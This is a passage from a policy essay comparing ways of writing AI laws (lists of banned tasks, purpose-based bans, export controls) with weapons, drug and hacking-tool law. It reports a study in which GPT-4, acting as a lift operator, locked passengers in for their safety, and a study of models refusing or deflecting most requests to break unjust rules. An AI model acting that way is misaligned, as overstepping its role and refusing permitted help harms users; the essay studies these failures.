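The words in AI laws also have borderline cases. Illinois restricts "therapy" by AI. That word plainly covers a product that advertises weekly treatment for depression, but much less clearly covers a general chatbot that asks a lonely user how his week has been. "Malware" plainly includes a program that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom, but a program that lets an employer control its staff's laptops remotely could be malware or office software.

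The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even the core is less settled than it looks. In his example, local patriots want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle on any ordinary reading, but it is hard to believe that whoever wrote the rule against vehicles meant to keep it out. A ban on generating hate speech raises the same question when a history teacher asks a model to translate a Nazi speech for her class. The translation would be hate speech in the ordinary sense, and deciding whether the ban should apply requires knowing what it is for.

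Hart had an answer to people who thought all law was this uncertain. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) summarises it as the point that doubt about some applications of a law does not show that its applications are doubtful in general. Most laws apply clearly to most cases, which is why people find them fairly easy to follow. This is a good defence of lists, as long as most requests to an AI fall in the core of clear cases.

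In an AI service, another model is often the first to judge whether a rule covers a borderline case. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of this going badly. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger told the model that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety.

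He and his colleagues then had a panel of models judge 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations, and tested two remedies borrowed from law. One was to rewrite an ambiguous rule until the judges disagreed less about it, much as a government agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. The other was to tell the judges which method of interpretation to use. Both made the models' judgements significantly more consistent, which is useful, though a panel can also agree on a bad reading.

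### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between precise and broad laws as largely a question of cost. Officials work out a rule's details once, when they write it, whereas courts have to work out what a standard requires each time they apply it. People who want to obey a standard also have to spend time, or pay lawyers, to predict what a court will decide.

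How often a rule will apply therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a precise rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard, but saves $50 each time someone applies it. The rule is cheaper if it will apply more than 20,000 times. If it will apply only ten times, the legislature has wasted nearly all of the extra $1 million. The cases also have to be alike, because a rule that settles one kind of case saves nothing on the others.

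Some AI tasks come up often and in much the same form. Thousands of people have asked image generators to undress someone in a photograph, and nearly every case depends on what the image shows and whether the person consented. Kaplow's argument supports a precise rule here, and Britain and the EU have both written one.

When a task is rare, there is a case for using a general standard instead of a specific rule. A biologist might ask a model to design an experiment on an organism that nobody has studied before. A drafter could spend months on a rule for such experiments that is never used, whereas a duty to avoid unreasonable risk only has to be worked out in detail when someone makes the request. However, a court would apply the standard after the experiment, which is too late if the organism has escaped. For tasks that are rare and very dangerous, somebody would have to apply the standard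 before the model answers. That would take a lot of work for each request, but there would be few requests.

### The longest lists available

The most detailed lists of forbidden AI tasks are the companies' own. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. The shortest policy, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, contained six, and the longest, Anthropic's, 69.

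The developers agreed on little. Twenty-six policies expressly prohibited misinformation and 21 prohibited harm to children, but only seven mentioned weapons and four mentioned material that encourages eating disorders. By contrast, 22 barred customers from using the models to train or build a competitor. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60 percent of the categories. Even that figure overstates agreement in one respect, because Klyman counted two policies as matching when neither mentioned a use. But he also generally treated differently worded bans as different, so some of the disagreement was only about wording.

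None of the 30 developers trusted its list to be complete, so all of them added a general ban on illegal content. This is how nine of them could leave out harm to children without permitting it. The general ban fills gaps, but it removes the list's main advantage because customers now have to know the law.

Klyman also found that developers of open-weight models prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for other developers, although they often could not enforce their policies against individual users. He suggested that prohibitions may burden a developer less when it cannot enforce them. In a shorter piece under the same title, Klyman noted that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

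By late 2025 the providers' lists still differed. Of the 15 broad categories that Davidson and colleagues used, only four were covered by all five providers: illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and abuse of the provider's own platform. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms covered weapons development, and only Anthropic's covered critical infrastructure. The researchers took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which gave those two companies an advantage in the comparison.

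They found several kinds of legitimate research that the terms appear to forbid or leave in doubt.

| Research | Term that causes the difficulty | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Security studies, including work that armed forces pay for | No national security or intelligence purposes without the company's approval | OpenAI |
| Online warning signs of extremist violence | No predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from traits or profiling | OpenAI |
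| Links between personality and online behaviour | No classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits | OpenAI |
| Emotion in speech or writing | No inferring a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Anthropic |
| Psychology experiments that compare chatbots with people | No passing off a chatbot as human | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek |

A security researcher could ask OpenAI for approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to a process for requesting it. Outsiders need to try to break a model's safeguards to check a company's claims, but these attempts would also violate the terms.

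Several of these terms closely follow Article 5 of the AI Act, but one seems to have become broader. The Act bans inferring emotions only at work and in education. OpenAI kept that limit, but the Anthropic term that Davidson and colleagues quote does not, so a ban aimed at employers and schools could also apply to a sociologist studying loneliness.

Davidson and colleagues present evidence of uncertainty about these terms, but not of blocked research. They did not interview researchers or show that any company had enforced the terms against one. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. This would help universities, which already have ethics committees, more than it would help independent researchers.

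### Models that refuse without judging the rule

When Kaplow wrote, applying a standard meant paying a person to think about the case. A language model can consider the circumstances of a request in seconds and for very little money. If models did this well, companies could rely much less on lists, even for common tasks.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models consider the merits of a rule before refusing to help someone break it. Their 1,290 invented cases involved 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs. In some cases, the authority had no right to make the rule. In others, the rule was unjust or absurd, the authority applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break a sound rule. In one case, a journalist wanted to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. Control cases involved fair rules,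 fairly applied. The researchers discarded cases in which a reasonable person could have defended the rule the user wanted to break.

The researchers put the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. Outside the control group, the models refused or deflected 14,650 of 19,430 requests, or 75.4 percent. Some requests called for inherently dangerous information, which might justify a refusal, but the models also failed to help in 59.6 percent of the cases that didn't.

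The models took some account of the merits, helping with 24.6 percent of the requests to break bad rules or make justified exceptions and 4.2 percent of the requests to break fair ones. Among the justified requests, they helped least often, 22.7 percent of the time, when the rule was valid but the user had a good reason for an exception. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants models to enforce a list, because a list cannot mention every emergency. Criminal courts can consider necessity or, under the British law on fake intimate images, a reasonable excuse. Prosecutors can also decide not to bring a case, whereas a user whose model has refused usually has nobody to appeal to.

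Making the models more permissive would not solve this. Grok-4 helped users break bad rules most often, in 58.0 percent of cases, but it also helped them break fair rules in 33.5 percent of the control cases. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with 7.7 to 10.8 percent of the requests outside the control group.

The headline figure is harsher than it first appears, because Pattison and colleagues counted a reply as a failure to help if the model suggested a complaint or a lawyer instead of a way around the rule. Some users would find that advice useful. In real use, a model also has only the user's account. A tenant may describe a fire regulation as her landlord's absurd whim, and the model cannot inspect the building.

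The researchers also report that in more than half of the refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, which suggests that they saw the problem and refused anyway. This finding is weaker than the others because GPT-5.4, which graded the replies, found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. The reviewers agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether the models had helped.

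### Where a list works

A list is still the best choice for some tasks. People can read it before they act, officials will usually apply it the same way, and a prosecutor has to prove only that the defendant did something on the list, not that it was unreasonable. Advance notice matters most when the penalty is prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. Klyman adds that a policy can influence people even if nobody enforces it, because most users don't want to produce forbidden material and companies' lawyers dislike legal risk. An unenforced policy probably influences firms more than individuals, since few people read the terms they agree to.

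These advantages matter most when nearly everyone who requests the task has a bad reason, and when an official or a filter can recognise the task from the request or the result. Sexual images of children meet both conditions, except in safety testing. A legislature can exempt such testing, as Britain has begun to do. Fake intimate images of adults nearly meet them, although the image alone does not show whether the person consented.

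A list also works for some duties on companies. New York's ban on companion chatbots suggesting to children that the chatbot is human is a fairly good example. An investigator can read the conversation and see whether that happened, but can't check for violations of the state's ban on flattery in the same way.

Lists of forbidden tasks work badly for security testing, malware analysis, emotion research and health advice, because most people who ask for help with these are probably honest and the requests don't contain the facts that would identify the rest. Lists work only partly for weapons. A list can include known nerve agents, and hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot how to make one, but it cannot include an agent that nobody has invented yet.

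## Can the law forbid purposes instead of tasks?

Long before anyone drafted rules for AI, diplomats had to deal with nerve agents that nobody had invented yet. They banned toxic chemicals based on their intended use, and kept a list mainly to guide inspections. Lawmakers have tried related methods for drugs and hacking tools, with more mixed results.

### A ban on every toxic chemical, with exceptions

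Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes.

Lawyers call this technique the general purpose criterion. It bans every item in a class unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in "types and quantities" consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army stores it to release over a town.

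The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what member states must declare and what inspectors check. A chemical doesn't have to be on a schedule to count as a weapon. Costanzi Research notes that the requirements are particularly stringent for Schedule 1, which includes the known nerve agents.

The difference became important in March 2018, when someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed, and it was not on any schedule. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how Britain accused Russia of involvement, Russia denied it, and a second incident with the same chemical killed someone in nearby Amesbury that summer. The poison counted as a chemical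 weapon without any amendment to the treaty, because the general purpose criterion already covered any toxic chemical used to harm people.

The treaty's members did not add it to a schedule until November 2019. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals, which Kelle estimates contained about 300 billion possible structures even on a restricted count. Russia's rival entries for the same two families covered seven structures. Critics of the broad version complained that it might include substances of fairly low toxicity. The members adopted the broad version together with four of Russia's proposals. This was the first change to the treaty's schedules, and it took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

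About ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. It combined features of the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on a schedule, even though the list had billions of entries. The general ban still applied, as it had in Salisbury.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar criterion without any schedules. Member states may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. This wording would cover germs that nobody has designed yet. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. The programme was plainly illegal, but the treaty had created no inspectorate, so other countries had no routine way to look for it. A list is worth keeping alongside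 a general ban largely because it gives inspectors somewhere to start.

### Drugs that stay ahead of the list

A chemist can change one part of a banned stimulant's molecule and sell a drug that has much the same effect but isn't on the list of banned substances. When the government bans the new drug, the chemist can change the molecule again. Britain's main drugs statute, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, came to control more than 500 new psychoactive substances, according to the Home Office (2018), and drug makers kept producing others.

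The U.S. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Under the act, courts must treat a substance as if it were on the strictest federal schedule if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug, its actual or intended effect is similar or greater, and the seller intends people to consume it. The list of restricted drugs still applies, but courts now also compare unlisted substances with the drugs on it.

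That left the question of what a seller has to know. In 2011, Stephen McFadden was selling powders known as "bath salts" to a video shop in Virginia. A jury convicted him after the judge said it only had to find that he had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug, and had intended people to consume it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could show either that he knew the law controlled it, even if he could not name it, or that he knew which analogue he was selling and what features made it one, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the judge's mistake had affected the verdict.

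Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed with part of this and would have required the defendant to know that the drug was controlled. He pointed out that a person can know which drug he has without knowing its legal status. Dextromethorphan and hydrocodone both suppress coughs, and people take both for fun, but only hydrocodone is a federally controlled substance.

An AI law that banned tasks "substantially similar" to those on a list would raise the same dispute and another about how to measure similarity. Chemists can at least compare two molecules atom by atom, but there is no agreed way to compare two requests. A request to repair a security flaw may resemble a request to exploit it more closely than two requests for help with break-ins resemble each other.

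Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effect rather than their resemblance to other drugs. It bans producing or supplying, for human consumption, any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition would cover coffee, so the Act exempts caffeine, along with alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It also protects healthcare and research. The maximum sentence for supply is seven years. Possession is a crime under the Act only if the person is in prison or another custodial setting, or intends to supply the substance.

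The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) judged that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Within six months, police had found that 332 retailers had stopped selling the new drugs and 31 "head shops", the specialist sellers, had closed. They also recorded 492 arrests in that time and 989 seizures by March 2017. The review counted about 270 prosecutions and 170 sentences. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs.

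The campaign group Transform reached nearly the opposite verdict in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018). It stressed that street dealers had taken over the trade, that use had not fallen among children or homeless people, and that new drugs were still appearing. The review's researchers acknowledged most of this, although their evidence on homeless and other vulnerable users varied by region. They also found that use in prisons had continued or grown, and that deaths had fallen in England and Wales but risen in Scotland. They could not prove what the Act had caused, because the ban applied everywhere at once and left them no comparison group.

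The two verdicts are easier to reconcile if we separate shopkeepers, who sold openly, from dealers, who sold in secret. Shopkeepers had a known address and a business to lose, which dealers did not, and many shopkeepers stopped selling before the Act came into force. The British results suggest that rules on AI are more likely to work on companies that openly offer a service than on people who run a model at home.

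The review also suggested that makers kept inventing drugs the new Act already covered because the older statute still carried heavier penalties for the drugs on its list. An unlisted drug was therefore a smaller legal risk. Makers may also have been avoiding lists in other countries. Even under a general ban, people have a reason to evade a list if the items on it carry much longer sentences.

### Programs for breaking into computers

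Honest and criminal users may want the same hacking tool and run it in the same way, which also complicates export controls on intrusion software. The main international rule is Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It requires members to outlaw making, selling, obtaining or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" certain computer crimes, such as illegal access or damage to data. It also covers possession and applies to passwords and access codes.

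The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* records that the drafters debated this wording at length. They considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove exclusive design. They also rejected covering every program and relying on the defendant's intent alone. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. Members must still require proof that the defendant acted without right and directly intended someone to use the tool for one of the listed crimes. The article's second paragraph exempts activities such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

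This wording would probably cover a criminal who retrains an open-weight model to write malware, but not the original model's developer. The British offence on tools for making child abuse images would probably apply in the same way to a model retrained to make them.

Germany added the article to its criminal code in 2007 as section 202c, but left out the word "primarily". The section punished anyone who prepared certain computer crimes by making or obtaining programs "whose purpose" was to commit them. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a firm that tested clients' security, partly with malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a professor who gave his students tools such as nmap, which gathers information about other computers. The third used Linux software and worried that merely installing nmap was a crime.

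In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court (BVerfG) found the complaints inadmissible because the law did not cover what the three complainants described. It held that a program's purpose is different from its suitability, so a tool may be ideal for break-ins and still be legal. Section 202c covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing such crimes, and that intention must be outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal users. This reading put nmap outside the offence.

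The testing firm's malware could well have met that definition, but the firm was not preparing a crime, since its clients had agreed to the tests. The court warned that passing such malware to untrustworthy people would be riskier. Someone who did so could be guilty even without wanting a crime, if he expected one and accepted it. Posting the program openly online would suggest this state of mind.

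The ruling did not end the anxiety. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which somebody uses it. In 2024, the justice ministry drafted a bill to separate security research clearly from punishable conduct (BMJ, 2024). According to heise online's *The new cybercriminal law*, the draft deliberately left section 202c alone and protected researchers through an exception to the related offence of illegal access. Critics replied that police could still investigate a researcher before anyone decided that the exception applied (heise online, *Hacker Paragraph*). An acquittal, or a helpful ruling from the highest court, comes too late to stop police from seizing a researcher's laptops during an investigation. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German computer scientists' society, was still objecting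 in August 2026.

### The shared design

These laws differ considerably, but most have a general ban and a set of protected purposes, and several use a list for a narrower function.

| Law | What it bans | What the list does | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals held for other than permitted purposes | Sets declarations and inspections | Peaceful, protective and some military uses, and law enforcement |
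| Biological Weapons Convention | Agents and toxins with no peaceful justification | No list | Protective and other peaceful uses |
| US Analogue Act | Drugs similar to listed ones | Supplies the comparison | Substances not meant for human consumption |
| UK Psychoactive Substances Act | Supplying psychoactive substances for consumption | A separate statute sets heavier penalties for listed drugs | Healthcare, research and exempt products |
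| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Tools designed mainly for computer crime | No list | Authorised testing and protection |

A legislature could write an AI offence on the same pattern. The following clause, drafted here as an illustration, deals with attacks on computers:

1. No person may instruct an AI system to do any work with the intention that anyone will use the result to enter, damage or disrupt a computer without authorisation.
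2. Such work may include finding a security flaw, writing code that exploits it, or hiding that code from security software. These are only examples.
3. Paragraph 1 does not restrict authorised testing, the repair or defence of computers, research or teaching.
4. A court may treat it as evidence of the forbidden intention that the kind or scale of the work does not fit the purpose the person claims. A statement of purpose to the AI system does not by itself prove that purpose.

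The first paragraph covers tasks that the drafters did not foresee. It also covers a project that a user splits into innocent-looking requests, because the user has the same intention in making each one. It applies whether or not the model complies, so it avoids the British uncertainty about whether a person can "request" something from a machine. The examples carry the same penalty as everything else, which removes the incentive that led British drug makers to keep redesigning molecules.

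Paragraph 4 borrows from the "types and quantities" test in the chemical weapons treaty. A tester hired by a clinic to check its appointment system does not need code that spreads by itself to every computer it finds. The clause is milder than the treaty. A government that stores far more of a toxic chemical than its stated purpose requires breaks the treaty, even if nobody proves it planned an attack. A similar rule for individuals would make people justify ordinary curiosity to a court, so the clause requires the prosecutor to prove intent.

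### A hard case

A security researcher buys a second-hand infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to patients. Hospitals still use the same model. She asks an AI to write code that exploits a flaw in the pump, and the code works on hers. She reports the flaw to the manufacturer, which ignores her for six months. She then publishes the code to force the manufacturer to fix the flaw, and a criminal gang uses it against a hospital.

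She has not broken the sample clause, because when she gave the instruction she intended to test a device she owned. Even if she already planned to publish, she wanted the manufacturer to fix the pump and did not intend the gang's attack. The result would be less certain under the looser German standard, because she published working attack code and may have expected and accepted its misuse.

A legislature could adopt that standard for the AI offence. This would make it easier to convict someone who sells attack code to strangers and does not care what they do with it, but it would also threaten teachers. The German professor believed that a few of his students misused the tools he gave them, and had heard of cases. The BVerfG did not have to decide whether he had accepted this, because the tools were legal. The sample clause has no such test of the tool, so only the required mental state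 would protect him. Requiring direct intention seems the better choice, even though some such sellers would escape conviction. If lawmakers think the researcher should have waited longer or withheld part of the code, they should regulate publication, since the gang got the code from the publication.

### Proving what somebody intended

A thief could buy the same pump and type the same request. The main objection to forbidding purposes is that a prosecutor cannot observe a person's intention, and the person can easily lie about it. The older laws all rely on outward evidence of intention, though this evidence is much better under some laws than others.

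The amount of a chemical often indicates whether it is meant as a weapon. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent may be testing gas masks, but one with several tonnes is not. The amount is less useful for detecting a planned assassination, which needs very little poison. Kelle asks how officials can know whether someone intends to use a chemical as a weapon, and notes that many would struggle even to recognise a scheduled chemical from its structure. In Navalny's case, the purpose was obvious once he had been poisoned, and the dispute was then about who was responsible. An OPCW team was ready to go to Russia but never went. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states asked Russia four questions, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them.

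American drug prosecutors rely on how the seller behaved. McFadden's packets often carried the words "not for human consumption", which he seems to have taken from the Analogue Act, even though he had compared his products to cocaine and crystal meth. The Supreme Court noted that concealment, evasiveness with the police and knowledge of a drug's effects can help prove what a seller knew. A false label may help the prosecution too, because it suggests that the seller knew which law he was avoiding.

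The British drug law leaves less to infer, because a laboratory can test whether a substance is psychoactive. Purpose can still matter in borderline cases. In *R v Chapman*, defendants who dealt in canisters of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, argued that the gas was an exempt medicine. According to the Home Office, the Court of Appeal rejected this because the canisters were not made for medical use and the intended supply was purely recreational.

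Under Article 6, the first test for a hacking tool is what the program was designed to do, which doesn't depend on what the defendant says about himself. This test is harder to apply to AI because the design of a general-purpose model reveals nothing about what a particular user wants. The sample clause therefore depends on intent in much the way that the Budapest drafters rejected, and this is its greatest weakness. Paragraph 4 helps only when a request is excessive enough to contradict the user's stated purpose, so it would miss a thief who is careful to ask for no more than a legitimate tester would.

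AI users often explain in writing what they want done, which creates a kind of evidence that drug dealers try not to leave. If someone asks for code to attack the pump, then for a list of hospitals that use it, and then for help with a ransom note, his purpose is fairly easy to prove. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, police would need to find the computer before they could read these requests.

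Honest users also need evidence of their purpose. heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties* reported that the German computer scientists' society wanted an easier way for researchers to prove good intentions, because the criteria were unclear. The BVerfG advised the testing firm to document its procedures and its clients' consent. The same records would work for a hired tester under the sample clause, and she could show her contract to an AI company before the model answered. The researcher with the second-hand pump has no client or contract, only a receipt, which doesn't prove good intentions because the thief would have one too.

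## How do export controls limit dual-use goods and know-how?

A company that sells machine tools abroad cannot be sure whether a buyer who says he makes bicycles is really making missiles. Governments address this problem with export controls, laws that require a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Like the chemical weapons treaty, these laws combine a list of controlled items with rules about purpose, but they put the duty on the seller rather than the user. Some also restrict advice, which is most of what an AI supplies.

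### One sale, question by question

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a gravity meter to a surveying firm abroad. It measures tiny differences in gravity, which can help a geologist find oil or a submarine navigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most American dual-use goods. Its *Steps for Using the EAR* explains how the manufacturer can determine how the regulations apply to the sale.

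The manufacturer first looks for the device on the Commerce Control List. Gravity meters are listed there and are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. Companies classify their own goods, though they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling. An honest mistake in classification does not remove the need for a licence. Goods that the regulations cover but the list does not mention fall into a residual class called EAR99.

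The exporter next checks the destination on a chart that lists countries against reasons for control. An X in the relevant box means the sale needs a licence, so the same meter may need one for some countries but not others.

The manufacturer then checks who is involved. It may not deal with anyone whose export privileges the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revoked, and it usually needs a licence to sell to a foreign organisation on the Entity List, a register of suspected security risks. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the list, mostly for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16.

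After that, the manufacturer has to consider what the buyer will do with the meter, since some uses need a licence whatever the item is. Finally, it looks for an exception. There are exceptions for temporary exports and spare parts, among other things, but they mostly lift only the requirements that come from the list and the chart.

If no exception applies, the manufacturer applies for a licence. BIS has nine days for a first review. It may then consult other agencies, usually the Defense, Energy and State Departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Committees settle disagreements between agencies. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

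### Unlisted goods and suspicious customers

Catch-all controls cover unlisted items when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user. An ordinary laboratory pump in class EAR99 needs a licence if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to make nerve gas. It matters for AI developers that the catch-all depends on what the seller knows about someone else's intentions, whereas the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty depends on the intentions of whoever holds the chemical.

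Under these rules, a seller "knows" a fact if he is sure of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if he ignores or deliberately avoids facts. This standard falls between knowledge and recklessness in ordinary criminal law. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter meant to break the law, but a prison sentence requires proof of a wilful violation.

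BIS publishes a list of more than two dozen "red flags" to help sellers. One example is a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Others are a customer offering cash for a machine that buyers normally finance, or turning down the installation that comes with it. Some newer entries concern computer chips, such as a factory connected by a bridge or tunnel to another factory that makes advanced chips.

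If the seller sees no red flags, it may generally believe what the customer says. If it sees one, it has to ask questions and reconsider. If the answers do not explain the red flag, the seller should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS. The guidance also warns firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying how they will use a product. BIS usually treats such a policy as making a violation worse. It can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm.

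A listed company can get around a name check by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to foreign firms at least half owned by listed parties, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes. Six weeks later, it suspended the rule as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

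### A letter to one company

BIS can send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular kind of export now needs a licence, even if the company hasn't noticed a problem itself. Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that BIS sends these letters privately and has used them more often in recent years.

In April 2025 the US government told the chip makers Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell certain chips to China. Nvidia had designed one of these, the H20, to stay within the limits on the control list. Nvidia said the government told it that the chip "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

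A letter lets officials close a gap in the list almost immediately, without publicly describing the gap to evaders. But other sellers don't learn of the restriction unless the recipient discloses it, so they may keep selling similar products. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so a mistaken letter could cost a company a lot of money before anyone outside the agency examined it.

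### The European catch-all

Under Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821), an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its national authority has told it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for military goods that were exported illegally. An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. An American exporter with the same knowledge needs a licence even if no official has told it so.

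The European version seems easier for a small firm without specialist lawyers, because the firm has to report what it knows but doesn't have to work out the legal result. The authorities of 27 member states make those decisions instead, and they may not agree.

Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance products, meaning those specially designed to monitor people covertly through their data. It applies when the products may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter must notify the authority if its "due diligence" shows such a purpose. This goes further than most export law, which deals mainly with weapons and military power. It would be a natural precedent for a government worried about AI systems that help track dissidents.

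### Help as well as goods

US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. An engineer in California who explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague in the same office may therefore have exported it to China. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons. For other foreign nationals, the country of export is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

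Other American rules restrict help more directly.

| Rule | Help that needs permission | Does it exempt help based only on published information? |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed exports (Commerce) | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | Yes, in general |
| Support by US persons (Commerce) | Services to certain weapons programmes and military intelligence bodies | Not automatically |
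| Defence services (State) | Helping foreign persons make, repair or use military equipment, or training foreign forces | No |
| Nuclear assistance (Energy) | Helping foreign nuclear programmes, such as with reactors or fuel | Yes, in general |

The rule on US persons covers Americans wherever they are, even if no American goods are involved. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), forbids "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" listed activities without a licence. These include work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, and military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Indirect help, such as arranging finance or freight, also counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses a licence if the help would make a material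 contribution to a weapons programme, and presumes it should refuse one for any help to the listed military intelligence bodies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the part on military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). It proposed extending the rule to ordinary foreign armed forces, arms production and intelligence services in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The regulation still did not contain that extension in August 2026.

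Officials tend to interpret "help" broadly. In 2025, BIS warned companies about dealing with certain advanced Chinese chips probably made in breach of American rules. Officials said that updating software on a computer that used such chips would count as servicing the chips if the software supported their use. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) calls the legal basis for this position unclear.

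The arms regulations require approval for defence services even when all the information comes from public sources, on the theory that an expert adds something by selecting and applying published facts. They also restrict technical data. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, after he gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project. He went to prison for four years.

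The nuclear rules, in Part 810 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, separate ordinary from sensitive help. A general authorisation covers most civilian reactor work for listed countries, so a company can start without applying, though it usually has to report the work. Anything else needs a specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy, including help with enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel for any country, even a close ally.

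How export controls treat published information matters a great deal for AI, because language models learn largely from published text. A rule that exempted everything public would let a model assemble a weapons plan from textbooks. The arms regulations avoid this, but they can also apply to a volunteer who explains a public manual to a foreign soldier. The rule on support by US persons seems the better starting point for AI because it is narrower, applying only to people who know that their work may help a listed programme.

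### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent time on them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now restricts this by requiring a licence when an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes.

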